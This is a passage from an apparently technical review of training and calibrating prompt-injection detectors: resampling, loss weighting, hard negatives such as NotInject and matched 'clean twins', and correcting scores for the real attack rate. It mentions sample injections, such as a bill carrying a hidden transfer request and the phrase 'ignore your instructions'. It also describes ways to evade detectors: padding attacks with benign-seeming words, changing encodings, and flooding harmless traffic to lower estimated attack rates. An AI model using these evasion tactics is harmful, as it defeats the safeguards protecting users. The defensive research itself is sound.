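Refitting only the intercept on the original data brought the median error to between −0.07 and 0.03. Repeating examples also made the scores too extreme, and SMOTE did so even more. Deleting examples often lowered the AUC, especially when positives were rare.

van den Goorbergh and colleagues conclude that balancing harms risk models because it spoils their calibration. This conclusion doesn't carry over directly to attack classifiers. Their original data had the true class frequencies, so balancing moved the scores away from the truth. A 90/10 attack dataset starts far from the truth, and balancing brings the scores closer to it.

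Deleting examples can do much more damage when the classes are very unequal. Zewen Liu tested ensembles of decision trees on a dataset with a class ratio of 70 to 1, and deleting examples raised their calibration error from 0.008 to 0.395. Liu attributes this mainly to the small training sets that remained. But correcting the scores for the changed ratio repaired the damage, which suggests that the change in ratio caused much of it.

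Undersampling could still improve the ranking of inputs in some cases. Dal Pozzolo, Caelen and Bontempi, in *When is undersampling effective in unbalanced classification tasks?*, point out that it has two opposing effects. It spreads out the scores of inputs that are unlikely to belong to the rare class, which makes them easier to rank, but the smaller training set makes every score noisier. The ranking improves where

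β / (p + β(1 − p))² > √(v_after / v_before)

Here β is the share of the common class that remains, p is the input's original probability of belonging to the rare class, and v is the variance of the estimated probability. In a simulation with 5% positives, balancing raised the rank correlation with the true probabilities from 0.30 to 0.75 on the inputs that met the condition.

In the 9,000/1,000 set, benign examples are the rare class and β is 1/9. If training on a fifth of the data makes the variance five times as large, the condition holds only for inputs with less than a 12.6% chance of being benign. A balanced classifier's boundary lies at 10%, so ranking would improve only slightly near the boundary, and it would become less reliable for inputs above 12.6%. The derivation also assumes that errors are equally large everywhere on the probability scale. On the log-odds scale, balancing only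 subtracts a constant and doesn't spread the scores out, which may be why logistic regression didn't improve.

A team that already has a 90/10 classifier can therefore expect much the same result from raising its threshold to 0.9 as from retraining on resampled data. Changing the threshold takes no training and is easy to undo. Retraining at one ratio gives a single combination of recall and false-positive rate, while a threshold sweep shows the full range. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* reaches a similar conclusion for tabular data. New variants of SMOTE beat the original in 79% of the decided comparisons in the papers that introduced them, but independent studies found that the gains shrink with strong models and well-chosen thresholds.

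### When the ratio matters beyond the threshold

A new threshold can't make up for benign examples that the classifier never saw. To test how much the class ratio matters, Weiss and Provost (2003), in *Learning When Training Data are Costly*, trained decision trees on 26 datasets at 13 ratios. They kept the training set size fixed within each dataset and corrected the trees' probabilities for the changed ratio. With balanced training sets, this correction improved results on all but one dataset and reduced the error rate by a relative 10.6% on average.

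No single ratio was best across the 26 datasets. For total errors, the natural ratio fell outside the best range on 9 datasets, and a 50/50 mix fell outside it on all 12 of the most skewed datasets. For AUC, which gives both classes equal importance, the 50/50 mix was within the best range on 19 datasets.

The most relevant results for attack classifiers are those in which the class that is rare in use made up 90% of the training set. These are the error rates on three of the datasets, after the correction:

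| Dataset | Natural share of the rare class | Error at the natural share | Error at 50% | Error at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the letter A | 3.9% | 2.8% | 5.4% | 18.1% |
| Recognising one handwritten digit | 9.9% | 4.7% | 3.4% | 9.7% |
| Census data on adults | 23.9% | 17.3% | 20.1% | 33.0% |

The correction failed to undo the effect of a 90% share. The letter dataset allowed fewer than 600 training examples, so at a 90% share of the letter A, the trees were trained on only about 60 examples of all other letters. Many branches therefore ended in groups that contained only A. The estimated probability of A in such a group is 100%, and no correction for the class ratio changes it. A neural network that separates its training data perfectly has a similar problem because its scores cluster near 0 and 1.

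Weiss and Provost studied which training examples to buy with a fixed budget. A team that already has 9,000 attacks would save only training time by deleting 8,000 of them. Their results therefore support spending the next budget on benign text more than they support deleting attacks.

In a much larger example, *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) trained two malware detectors on Android apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from the next four years, of which about 10% were malware. The detectors were Drebin, a linear classifier, and DeepDrebin, a neural network that uses the same features.

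| Detector | Malware in training | False positives | Missed malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | about 10% | 3,201 | 13,251 |
| Drebin | 55% | 12,053 | 10,409 |
| Drebin | 95% | 48,891 | 5,878 |
| DeepDrebin | about 10% | 4,711 | 13,180 |
| DeepDrebin | 95% | 86,487 | 1,844 |

With 95% malware in training, Drebin's false positives rose fifteenfold and its misses fell by 56%, as a skewed ratio should cause. But the number and selection of harmless apps changed along with the ratio. Kan and colleagues raised the share of malware by removing harmless apps, and going from 10% to 95% this way leaves about one in 170 of the harmless apps. They also favored apps close to the decision boundary when choosing which to keep.

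Kan and colleagues argue that retraining with a new ratio is not equivalent to moving the threshold, because it changes the shape of the decision boundary as well as its position. This is plausible when most of the harmless apps are removed to change the ratio, but they did not compare the retrained detectors with the original ones at other thresholds. The gains from choosing the best ratio were small. Drebin's average F1 over the four years rose from 0.50 to 0.51 with 55% malware in training, and DeepDrebin's rose from 0.49 to 0.53 with 20% malware.

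### The TWGuard experiment

Chu and colleagues varied the class ratio when training TWGuard, their Taiwanese version of Llama Guard 3, using one set with 7% unsafe prompts and two balanced sets. Only one of the balanced sets included unsafe prompts that a language model had generated from harmless ones. The test set had 665 prompts, 20% of them unsafe, so the error rates are based on very few errors.

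| Training set | Examples | False-positive rate | Recall | False positives | Missed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7% unsafe | 16,267 | 0.2% | 94.0% | 1 | 8 |
| Balanced, with generated prompts | 2,336 | 0.9% | 96.2% | 5 | 5 |
| Balanced, without generated prompts | 1,078 | 1.7% | 97.7% | 9 | 3 |

Classifiers trained on a higher share of unsafe prompts had more false positives and fewer misses, as the class-ratio formula predicts. But the difference between one and five false positives could be chance. Even if the one false positive were also among the five, McNemar's mid-p test would give p = 0.06. The difference between one and nine is harder to attribute to chance, since p is about 0.01 or less.

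A larger problem with the comparison is that the training sets differ in size. The 7% set and the balanced set with generated prompts both contain about 1,168 unsafe prompts, but the 7% set has about 15,100 safe prompts and the balanced set has only 1,168. Chu and colleagues think the natural mix helps the model avoid over-predicting "unsafe", but seeing thirteen times as many safe prompts could have had the same effect. The area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on any one threshold, was also slightly higher for the 7% set (0.970 against 0.950). Shifting all the scores by the same amount would have left this area unchanged, so the extra safe prompts may also have helped the model rank unsafe prompts above safe ones.

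Training on all 16,267 prompts with a loss weighted 50/50 between attacks and benign examples would separate the two explanations, but Chu and colleagues did not report doing this. Their results show that balanced training does not always cause severe over-flagging, since all three versions of TWGuard had fewer false positives than the 14 that Llama Guard 3 had on the same test before any fine-tuning.

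### Loss weights in large networks

Weighting the loss may stop working if training goes on for long enough. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs, with class weights from 256:1 to 1:256. The weights strongly affected predictions early in training. After 1,000 passes through the data, they had no clear relation to the share of images classified as dogs. Networks trained with different class weights agreed on 82% of test images on average, compared with 78% for networks that differed only in their random starting point.

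The likely reason is that the networks could separate the training data perfectly. Once every example is on the correct side of the boundary, the network can keep lowering the loss by making its log-odds larger. The examples closest to the boundary then dominate the loss. For linear models, earlier theoretical work had proved that the boundary settles as far as possible from the closest examples of both classes, so its final position depends on where those examples lie, not on their weights. Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) later gave a formal account of this effect in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*.

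By the same argument, repeating examples should also lose its effect, because copies lie in the same place as the originals. Deleting examples can still have an effect because it can remove the ones closest to the boundary. When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class, the networks assigned more test images to the larger class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not restore the balance. They suggest deleting examples instead of using weights when the dataset is large enough.

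Attack classifiers usually train too briefly for this to matter. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT, an older encoder of the same general type as DeBERTa, to recognise paraphrases. The effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 passes to settle, whereas developers normally fine-tune BERT for three or four. A developer who weights the loss for two or three passes should therefore see most of the intended shift, and can check this by measuring the share of inputs flagged after each pass.

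In these experiments, regularisation with an L2 penalty, which discourages large network weights, preserved some of the effect in longer training, but dropout, which switches off random units during training, did not. With an L2 penalty, the size of the shift depends on the strength of the penalty as well as on the class weights, so a developer can no longer predict it from the class ratio. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) mentions a later alternative, importance tempering, which also aims to improve the boundary in such networks.

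### Six strategies on five guard models

There is little evidence on which method of correcting class imbalance works best for guard models, and the clearest comparison concerns the opposite problem, too few harmful examples. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five guards to judge whether a model's response to a prompt was harmful, using data in which only 3.6% of the responses were. They tried ordinary cross-entropy, a weighted loss, oversampling, undersampling, weighted oversampling and focal loss. For each guard, they chose the strategy with the highest recall on validation data, using F1 to break near-ties.

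| Guard | Chosen strategy | Precision on the test set | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI's DeBERTa-v3 | Ordinary cross-entropy | 64.4% | 75.5% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | Oversampling | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 | Weighted loss | 74.9% | 87.6% |
| WildGuard | Oversampling | 57.6% | 75.9% |
| LAYA | Focal loss | 60.3% | 71.5% |

Undersampling was not selected for any of the guards. To make 20% of the examples harmful, it would have kept only about 5,500 of the 29,710 training pairs. Mishra and colleagues don't report how close the other strategies came to the selected ones, so some of the choices may reflect small random differences. They also tuned each guard's threshold on validation data afterwards, which would hide most of the difference between strategies that only shift the scores. Choosing by recall also favours strategies that flag more, so a team trying to reduce over-flagging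 would need a different rule, such as the highest recall at a fixed false-positive rate.

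## Adding benign examples that resemble attacks

Hard negatives, which are benign examples that resemble attacks, directly address a classifier's tendency to treat a word such as "ignore" as a sign of an attack. A few of them can reduce this error more than a large amount of ordinary benign text.

### Why the kind of benign text matters

In an earlier example, "ignore" appeared in 30% of attacks and 1% of real benign inputs, but in only 0.1% of the benign training examples. With 1,000 training examples of each class, 300 attacks and one benign example contain the word. Suppose one developer adds 1,000 more benign examples from the same sources, and another adds nine, all containing "ignore". The table shows how each addition affects the results for the two prompts from that example, a harmless question about which compiler warnings to ignore and an attack that doesn't use the word.

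| Training data | Harmless prompt with "ignore" | Attack without "ignore" |
|---|---|---|
| Original 1,000 attacks and 1,000 benign examples | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 similar benign examples added | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Nine benign examples with "ignore" added | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The thousand examples double the benign class, which lowers the log-odds of an attack by 0.69 for every prompt. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier now misses the attack, but it still flags the harmless prompt because the word is still 300 times as common in attacks as in benign examples. The nine examples lower the log-odds by only 0.01 through the class ratio, but they raise the word's frequency among benign examples to its real value of 1%. Random text from real traffic would also correct the frequency, but it would take about 9,000 examples to reach 0.9%.

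Adding too many of these examples can make the classifier miss attacks. After about 430 benign examples with "ignore", the word would be equally common in both classes and would no longer be evidence for either class, so an attack that consists of little more than "ignore your instructions" might get through. A neural network can avoid some of this loss by learning which uses of the word are harmful, but only if the added examples include enough different harmless uses.

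### InjecGuard and the NotInject prompts

Dixon and colleagues had already used targeted benign text to correct a toxicity classifier. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) applied the idea to prompt injection. It introduced a test for over-flagging and a way to generate the benign examples missing from the training data.

Li and Liu built the test, NotInject, by ranking words by frequency in a collection of attacks and in a collection of benign prompts, then picking out words that ranked much higher among the attacks. They used GPT-4o-mini to remove irrelevant words. Three people with security expertise then rated, on a five-point scale, how often each remaining word appears in attacks, and Li and Liu kept the words that averaged above 3. They used GPT-4o-mini again to write harmless sentences containing these words, 113 with one of them, 113 with two and 113 with three. After an automatic check,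 people reviewed all 339 sentences to confirm that they were harmless.

The training method doesn't use NotInject. It finds the biased words by testing the classifier itself:

1. Train the classifier, a DeBERTa-v3 model, on the available attacks and benign examples.
2. Give it every token in its vocabulary (a word or part of a word), one at a time. A single token can't be an injection, so any token it flags is biased.
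3. Ask GPT-4o-mini for benign sentences that combine one, two or three of the flagged tokens, and filter out any that could be harmful.
4. Add these sentences to the training data and train a new classifier from scratch.

Li and Liu generated 1,000 sentences, but their list of training data includes only 762, presumably because the filter removed the rest. They also tried adding 435 attacks in 17 formats, such as CSV files and web pages, that were rare in the original data. The table shows the effect of each step on attacks from the PINT and BIPIA benchmarks and on ordinary benign prompts from PINT and WildGuard.

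| Training | NotInject prompts flagged | Ordinary benign prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original data | 24.8% | 21.5% | 70.2% |
| With attacks in rare formats | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| With those attacks, then fine-tuned further on the benign sentences | 31.9% | 17.9% | 74.8% |
| With those attacks and the benign sentences, trained from scratch | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |

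The class ratio can't be the cause of the over-flagging here. Only about a fifth of the training examples were attacks, which lowers the log-odds of an attack by about 1.4 compared with a balanced set, and the classifier still flagged over a third of NotInject. Adding the 1,000 sentences enlarged the benign class by less than 2%, yet it reduced false positives and slightly raised recall. A higher threshold can also reduce false positives, but it cannot raise recall.

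Fine-tuning the existing classifier on the new data helped much less than retraining. Li and Liu don't explain why, but the result is consistent with the CIFAR-10 experiment described earlier, in which a network that was already confident barely responded to new data.

The number of added sentences affects recall:

| Sentences generated | NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
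| 500 | 25.4% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 71.1% |

Li and Liu chose 1,000 because it gave the best average over benign prompts, attacks and NotInject, so NotInject influenced the design even though none of its prompts were in the training data. GPT-4o-mini generated both the training sentences and the NotInject sentences from the same instructions, so they probably resemble each other in style. On PINT's hard negatives, which have a different origin, the method reduced the share flagged only from 12.1% to 8.9%. That smaller gain is probably a better guide to results on other text.

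Testing single tokens also can't find a phrase such as "act as a", or a format such as a tool output, if none of its tokens is flagged on its own. Li and Liu point out that wrongly picking a token does little harm. If the test wrongly picks "book", the training set gains a few harmless sentences about books.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the final version as *PIGuard*, the name the detector now has.

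### How other detectors do on NotInject

A low false-positive rate on NotInject means little without the recall. Li and Liu tested these detectors on the same data:

| Detector | NotInject prompts flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| FMOPS | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 77.4% |
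| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

The first three flag almost everything that contains a suspicious word. Llama Guard 3 flags almost nothing, because it detects harmful content, and most injections contain none. InjecGuard comes close to GPT-4o, a far larger model, and takes 15 milliseconds per prompt instead of about eight seconds. But its training data included 558 attacks from BIPIA's training portion, so half of the attack test used a kind of attack it was trained on.

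Several later systems do better on NotInject. In *CourtGuard* (2025), detectors that prompt a general language model for a verdict flagged fewer than 10% of the prompts, and the best flagged 0.9%. *Safety Reconstructed* reports that Llama Guard 4 flagged three of the 339 prompts, and Qwen3Guard and WildGuard flagged five each. But like Llama Guard 3, these guards classify prompts by harmfulness, so they may also miss many injections.

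NotInject can still reveal false positives that don't appear on other test sets. In *Beyond Pattern Matching*, Munirathinam (2026) added a component to a rule-based detector to recognise reworded versions of known attacks. On deepset's dataset, F1 rose from 0.033 to 0.378, and the component caused no false positives among the 56 benign prompts. On NotInject, the false-positive rate rose from 0.9% to 3.8%.

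### Training on NotInject itself

Hashmi and colleagues tested hard negatives on a classifier trained almost entirely on attacks. They combined LLMail-Inject with BIPIA, which has 146 attack rows for every benign one, and trained a logistic regression on word and word-pair frequencies. They weighted the classes equally in the loss, which should remove the constant that the class ratio would otherwise add to the scores. The classifier still flagged 65.2% of NotInject.

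| Training data | NotInject prompts flagged | F1 on BIPIA | AUC on BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject and BIPIA | 65.2% | 0.770 | 0.899 |
| LLMail-Inject, BIPIA and NotInject | 0.6% | 0.730 | 0.904 |

The added prompts removed nearly all of the false positives at a cost of 0.04 in F1, and the AUC hardly changed.

Hashmi and colleagues also tried raising the threshold until a detector flagged only about 5% of NotInject. The detector trained on LLMail-Inject alone then caught only 36.9% of BIPIA's attacks. They conclude that the scores of attacks and hard negatives overlap too much for a threshold to separate them. They are probably right, but the 36.9% figure overstates the problem, because that detector was already poor at separating BIPIA's attacks from its benign rows, with an AUC of 0.572.

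A second comparison avoids this weakness. Hashmi and colleagues built a larger system that combines several classifiers with rules and a check on whether an email asks for something the user did not. They trained it with and without NotInject prompts, each time using a separate part of NotInject to choose a strict threshold. With the prompts in training, the system had a mean F1 of 0.451 over five benchmarks and flagged none of 113 unseen NotInject prompts. Without them, its mean F1 was 0.038 and it flagged six. The strict threshold kept false positives low in both cases, but the system trained without hard negatives caught almost no attacks.

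These results probably overstate the benefit for real traffic, because the training and test prompts come from the same set of 339. NotInject's prompts have 678 slots for 113 trigger words, so each word appears about six times on average. If the words are spread evenly, a random third of the prompts contains about nine in ten of them. A classifier based on word frequencies can therefore learn nearly the whole list from the training third. Shire and Kim had similar success when their hard negatives matched the style of their test prompts, but almost none on prompts from outside collections.

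A detector can also pass NotInject but miss unfamiliar attacks. At the strict threshold, the version of the system with the best mean F1 flagged 2.1% of NotInject but caught only 2.3% of the attacks in NVIDIA's dataset, which it wasn't trained on. GPT-4.1-mini, with no training for the task, flagged 1.5% of NotInject and caught 75.2% of the NVIDIA attacks.

Covering a topic with benign examples may not be enough either. SecAlign's training data included benign security documents labelled as safe, but the defence still often refused harmless security text. *The Autonomy Tax* suggests that the model learned to associate attacks with the combination of security terms and words such as "override". Hard negatives would need to contain both to correct this.

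### Matched negatives

NotInject's sentences share words with attacks but little else, while a matched negative is the same as an attack example in everything except the attack. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested matched negatives on probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activations. Their probes detect whether an agent has just read a tool output containing an injection.

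Developers usually train such probes on recordings of attacked agents. The positive examples are the moments just after the agent reads an injection, and the negatives are all other moments in the same recordings. As a result, the two classes also differ in how far the conversation has progressed and how much text the agent has just read. A logistic regression that used seven such measures and none of the words reached an AUC of 0.96 to 0.98 in this standard test.

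Kale and Vishwanath therefore added two kinds of benign example. A clean twin is the same point in the same task without the injection. In one banking task, the agent opens a bill containing an injected block of text, apparently from the user, that asks for a bank transfer. The clean twin is the same bill without that block. A look-alike keeps the block and its signature but replaces the request with a harmless notice that a planning review has moved to Friday. Kale and Vishwanath also added attacks without the special formatting, so that the probe could not learn to flag only attacks with that formatting.

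They trained probes for six open models on AgentDojo's simulated applications, then tested them on new tasks in the same applications and on applications left out of training. The table shows the median percentage flagged at a threshold of 0.5. "Harmless instructions" are sentences such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. The probes' training data contained no such sentences.

| Applications | Training | Clean twins | Look-alikes | Harmless instructions | Plain-text attacks |
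|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Standard probe | 80% | 98% | 90% | 98% |
| Familiar | New classifier, standard data | 59% | 95% | 81% | 97% |
| Familiar | New classifier, matched negatives | 17% | 11% | 33% | 96% |
| New | Standard probe | 70% | 94% | 82% | 95% |
| New | New classifier, standard data | 39% | 81% | 58% | 89% |
| New | New classifier, matched negatives | 6% | 10% | 15% | 58% |

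In familiar applications, false positives fell sharply and the probes still caught nearly all plain-text attacks. Changing how the classifier was fitted, alone, reduced the false-positive rate on clean twins from 80% to 59%. Adding matched negatives produced the rest of that improvement and nearly all of the improvement on look-alikes.

A further experiment tested whether the kind of benign example matters, apart from the number added. With the classifier otherwise unchanged, adding clean twins reduced the share of twins flagged from 57% to 22%, while adding the same number of clean examples from other points in the conversation reduced it only to 45%. Adding clean twins did little to stop the probes from flagging look-alikes, and they still flagged 89% of them, so each kind of false positive needed its own examples.

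The benefit carried over only partly to other attack formats. Kale and Vishwanath began harmless notices with "TODO:" or a fake system-message header, formats that appeared only in attacks in the probes' training data. In familiar applications, the matched negatives reduced the share of these notices flagged from 92% to 49%, compared with 11% for look-alikes in the format used for training.

In new applications, false positives stayed low but the probes missed far more plain-text attacks. The probes gave lower scores overall, so lowering the threshold would recover some of these attacks. How well the probes ranked attacks above clean twins varied by model. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the twins, matched negatives raised the share of attacks caught from 30% to 82% for Gemma 4 but lowered it from 62% to 58% for Nemotron 3 Nano.

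A strict threshold also removes much of the advantage of matched negatives. Kale and Vishwanath set thresholds that flagged 1% of a new application's normal tool outputs. At those thresholds, the standard probe caught 87% of the attacks that had fooled the agent, while the probe with matched negatives caught 74%. In familiar applications, the standard probe caught 86% and the probe with matched negatives caught 94%.

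Matched negatives also reduce over-flagging in classifiers that read text. A logistic regression on the words of the latest tool output flagged 81% of benign look-alikes in familiar applications after standard training and 4% after training with matched negatives. The share of plain-text attacks it caught fell from 92% to 85%. In new applications, it caught no plain-text attacks at a threshold of 0.5 after either kind of training.

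All of these attacks come from one benchmark, which reuses the same attacker's bank account or email address throughout an application. The classifier may detect some attacks in familiar applications by recognising those details.

### A procedure for an attack classifier

The experiments suggest the following steps for a team whose classifier over-flags particular kinds of input:

1. Collect false positives from real traffic. When attacks are rare, most flags are false positives, so reviewing a few hundred flags should yield plenty of hard negatives. Reviewers need to be careful, because an attack labelled benign teaches the classifier to let similar attacks through.

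2. Sort the false positives by word, topic and format to see what is missing from the training data. In the sample that Hashmi and colleagues examined, 30% were technical instructions, 26% were discussions of security or platforms, 20% used a trigger word in another sense and 16% were creative or role-play prompts. Generated sentences can fill gaps, but they should supplement real text. Kholkar and Ahuja (2025), in *CAPTURE*, report that training on generated examples tailored to an application's context reduced both false positives and misses, mainly on test sets built with the same framework.

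3. Pair each attack with a clean twin. For an injection hidden in an email, this is the same email without the injection, and a look-alike has a harmless notice in its place. If many attacks share one email, the twin should appear once for each of them. Kale and Vishwanath found that this reduced the share of twins flagged to 22%, compared with 30% when each twin appeared only once. A direct attack has no surrounding document, so its closest equivalent is a harmless request with the same wording or format. Any new format of attack needs benign examples in that format too, as Akhi's encoded prompts showed.

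4. Set aside whole sources for testing before generating or copying anything. At least one collection of hard negatives should have different authors from the training examples, and one application should be absent from training altogether. All variants of a document, including its twin, belong on the same side of the split.

5. Retrain from scratch and compare recall with the old classifier's at the same false-positive rate. The test should include attacks that use the trigger words, attacks without special formatting and attacks from an unfamiliar source. It should also include attacks padded with harmless text. In the tests by Hashmi and colleagues, random padding from benign emails did not reduce recall, but repeating words that the classifier associated with benign text, such as "please" and "creative", did. If recall falls too far, the team can try fewer hard negatives or a wider variety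 of them.

The retrained classifier also needs a new threshold, chosen on a random sample of traffic. Hard negatives are much more common in its training data than in real traffic, so its benign examples no longer represent ordinary input, and the class-ratio formula alone can't correct its scores.

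## Correcting the scores for the attack rate in use

A team can correct a classifier's scores without retraining it by subtracting a constant from the log-odds of each score. The conversion formula gives the constant from the share of attacks in the training data and the attack rate in use, which the team usually has to estimate. Overconfident scores need a further correction, which the team can fit on labelled data.

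### What the correction does to the errors

Suppose the worked example's 90/10 classifier screens 10,000 messages, 100 of them attacks. The table shows its errors at a threshold of 0.5 with no correction, with a correction for the training ratio alone, and with the full correction for a 1% attack rate.

| Subtracted from the log-odds | False positives among 9,900 benign inputs | Missed attacks out of 100 | Precision |
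|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,190 | 1 | 4% |
| 2.20 | 660 | 7 | 12% |
| 6.79 | 12 | 51 | 80% |

Subtracting 2.20 from each score has the same effect as balanced training, with 67 false positives and 67 misses per 1,000 inputs of each class. Subtracting 6.79 almost eliminates false positives, but the classifier then misses half the attacks. It makes 63 errors in total, fewer than at any other threshold, compared with 100 if it flagged nothing.

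Minimising total errors is the wrong aim if a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm. If it does over 15 times as much harm, subtracting only 2.20 leads to less total harm than the full correction, despite about 650 more false alarms. The fully corrected scores are still useful, because a score of 0.1 means a 10% chance of an attack, so the team can set its threshold according to the relative harm of missed attacks and false alarms.

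The estimate of the attack rate doesn't have to be very accurate. A team that assumed 2% instead of 1% would subtract 0.70 too little, and total errors would rise only from 63 to about 68.

### Labelling a random sample

Labelling a random sample of traffic gives the most dependable estimate of the attack rate. At a 1% attack rate, a sample of 1,000 messages contains about 10 attacks, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.5% to 1.8%.

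Labelling only flagged messages finds more attacks for the same effort. The 90/10 classifier would flag about 2,290 of the 10,000 messages, including 99 of the attacks. A random 1,000 of those flagged messages would contain about 43 attacks, from which the team could estimate that flagged attacks make up between 0.7% and 1.3% of all traffic. The team also has to label unflagged messages to check for attacks that the classifier missed. Even if it found none in 1,000 of them, missed attacks could still make up 0.3% of traffic.

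Both samples go out of date when the attack rate changes, and reviewers may overlook well-disguised attacks.

### Working back from the share of inputs flagged

A team can also estimate the attack rate without labelling any new traffic. The share of inputs flagged is πr + (1 − π)f, where π is the attack rate, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate. Solving for π gives:

π = (share flagged − f) / (r − f)

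The 90/10 classifier has a recall of 98.7% and a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If it flags 22.9% of traffic, the estimated attack rate is (22.9 − 22.1)/(98.7 − 22.1) = 0.8/76.6, or about 1%.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) develops this approach for any number of classes by inverting the confusion matrix. The method works even if the classifier is biased or its scores are uncalibrated. It requires each class to look the same in use as in the labelled data, the labelled data to include every class that occurs in use, and the matrix to be invertible. With two classes, the matrix is invertible whenever recall differs from the false-positive rate.

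The estimated attack rate is unreliable when attacks are rare. If the team measured the false-positive rate on 1,000 benign inputs, the 95% interval for that rate is 19.6% to 24.8%, and the estimated attack rate could be anywhere from −2.6% to 4.2%. A stricter threshold narrows this range considerably. At the threshold that corresponds to subtracting 6.79, recall is 48.7% and the false-positive rate is about 0.1%, so most flagged inputs are attacks. With the same 1,000 benign inputs, the estimated attack rate then ranges from 0.1% to 1.2%, ignoring the smaller uncertainty in recall.

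Negative estimates are common in practice, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation*, which restricts the estimate to possible values and chooses the most likely one. *Adapting Classifiers To Changing Class Priors During Deployment* (Daba, McIntosh and Mahalanobis, 2023) uses constrained least squares instead. With two classes, both methods replace a negative estimate with zero. An attack rate of zero makes every corrected score zero, so the classifier never flags anything. A team that automates the estimate should therefore set a minimum rate.

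Daba and colleagues also derive a simpler estimate, which multiplies the share flagged by precision and divides by recall, both measured on a balanced test set. They then assume that precision and recall are about equal, so the estimate is just the share flagged. Using that share improved accuracy in most of their image experiments, but here it would give an estimate of 23% instead of 1%. Including precision and recall would lower the estimate only to 19%, because precision depends on the attack rate that the team is trying to find.

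### The iterative method

Counting flags ignores the difference between a score of 0.51 and one of 0.99. Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, use the scores themselves, in an instance of the expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm:

1. Start with the share of attacks in the training data as the estimate.
2. Use the conversion formula to correct every score in a batch of unlabelled traffic from the training share to the current estimate.
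3. Average the corrected scores. This average is the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, always starting from the original scores, until the estimate stops changing.

For the 90/10 classifier on a large batch with a 1% attack rate, the estimate starts at 90% and falls to 26%, 6.4%, 2.7%, 1.7% and 1.3%, then gradually approaches 1%. The last round also produces the corrected scores.

Saerens and colleagues tested the iterative method on small neural networks trained on balanced data. On an artificial dataset where the true share of one class was 10%, the method's estimates averaged 14.7%, compared with 18.1% for estimates from the confusion matrix. Correcting the scores raised accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6% with the iterative estimates and to 93.1% with the confusion matrix estimates. Using the true share would have raised it to 94.0%. On three medical datasets with a true share of 20%, the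 iterative estimates ranged from 18.0% to 24.8%.

None of these tests used a share below 10%. Overestimating the share by five percentage points does little harm when the true share is 20%, but at a 1% attack rate it would make the estimate six times the true rate. Correcting scores when the class ratio hasn't changed can also slightly lower accuracy, so Saerens and colleagues recommend first using a likelihood-ratio test to check for a change. Most teams with an attack-heavy training set can skip this test, since they already know the ratio has changed.

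The method depends on calibrated scores. If a network triples all the log-odds in the worked example, the estimate settles at about 12% instead of 1%. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) measured how much calibrating the scores first helps. The table shows the median squared error of the estimated ratios between new and old class frequencies, for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on 8,000 images after a large shift. The table's version of the confusion-matrix method uses average scores instead of counts.

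| Calibration before estimating | Iterative method | Confusion-matrix method |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00795 | 0.00092 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.00693 | 0.00091 |
| Bias-corrected temperature scaling | 0.00022 | 0.00104 |

Without calibration, the iterative method was much less accurate than the confusion-matrix method. Temperature scaling, which has no offset, barely helped, but adding an offset for each class made the iterative method more accurate than the confusion-matrix method. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* disputes that this combination is the best available, because its constrained confusion-matrix method did better in most of its tests.

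Alexandari and colleagues also recommend starting from the average score on a held-out sample of the original data instead of the share of attack labels. Otherwise the method can indicate a change in the class ratio when there has been none. They also proved that the likelihood has no separate local peaks. Saerens and colleagues had thought such peaks could trap the procedure.

### When attacks change in kind

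Both methods that use unlabelled traffic assume that attacks and benign inputs each look the same as before, but attackers have a strong incentive to change how their attacks look. Suppose a new encoding reduces recall at the strict threshold from 48.7% to 10% while the attack rate doubles to 2%. The classifier then flags only 0.32% of traffic, and the confusion-matrix formula gives an attack rate of 0.4%. A team that trusted this estimate would lower its scores further and miss more attacks.

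A change in benign traffic causes the opposite error. If a new application raises the false-positive rate at the strict threshold from about 0.1% to 1%, the estimated attack rate rises from 1% to 2.8%, even though the number of attacks hasn't changed. Such changes are plausible, because ProtectAI's second detector flagged far more harmless tool outputs than it did ordinary web pages. Using a false-positive rate from a public benchmark could therefore make the estimate meaningless.

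Attackers may also be able to exploit an automatic correction. An attacker could send thousands of harmless messages to lower the estimated attack rate, which would also lower the score of a later attack. Setting a minimum for the estimated rate would limit how far the score could fall.

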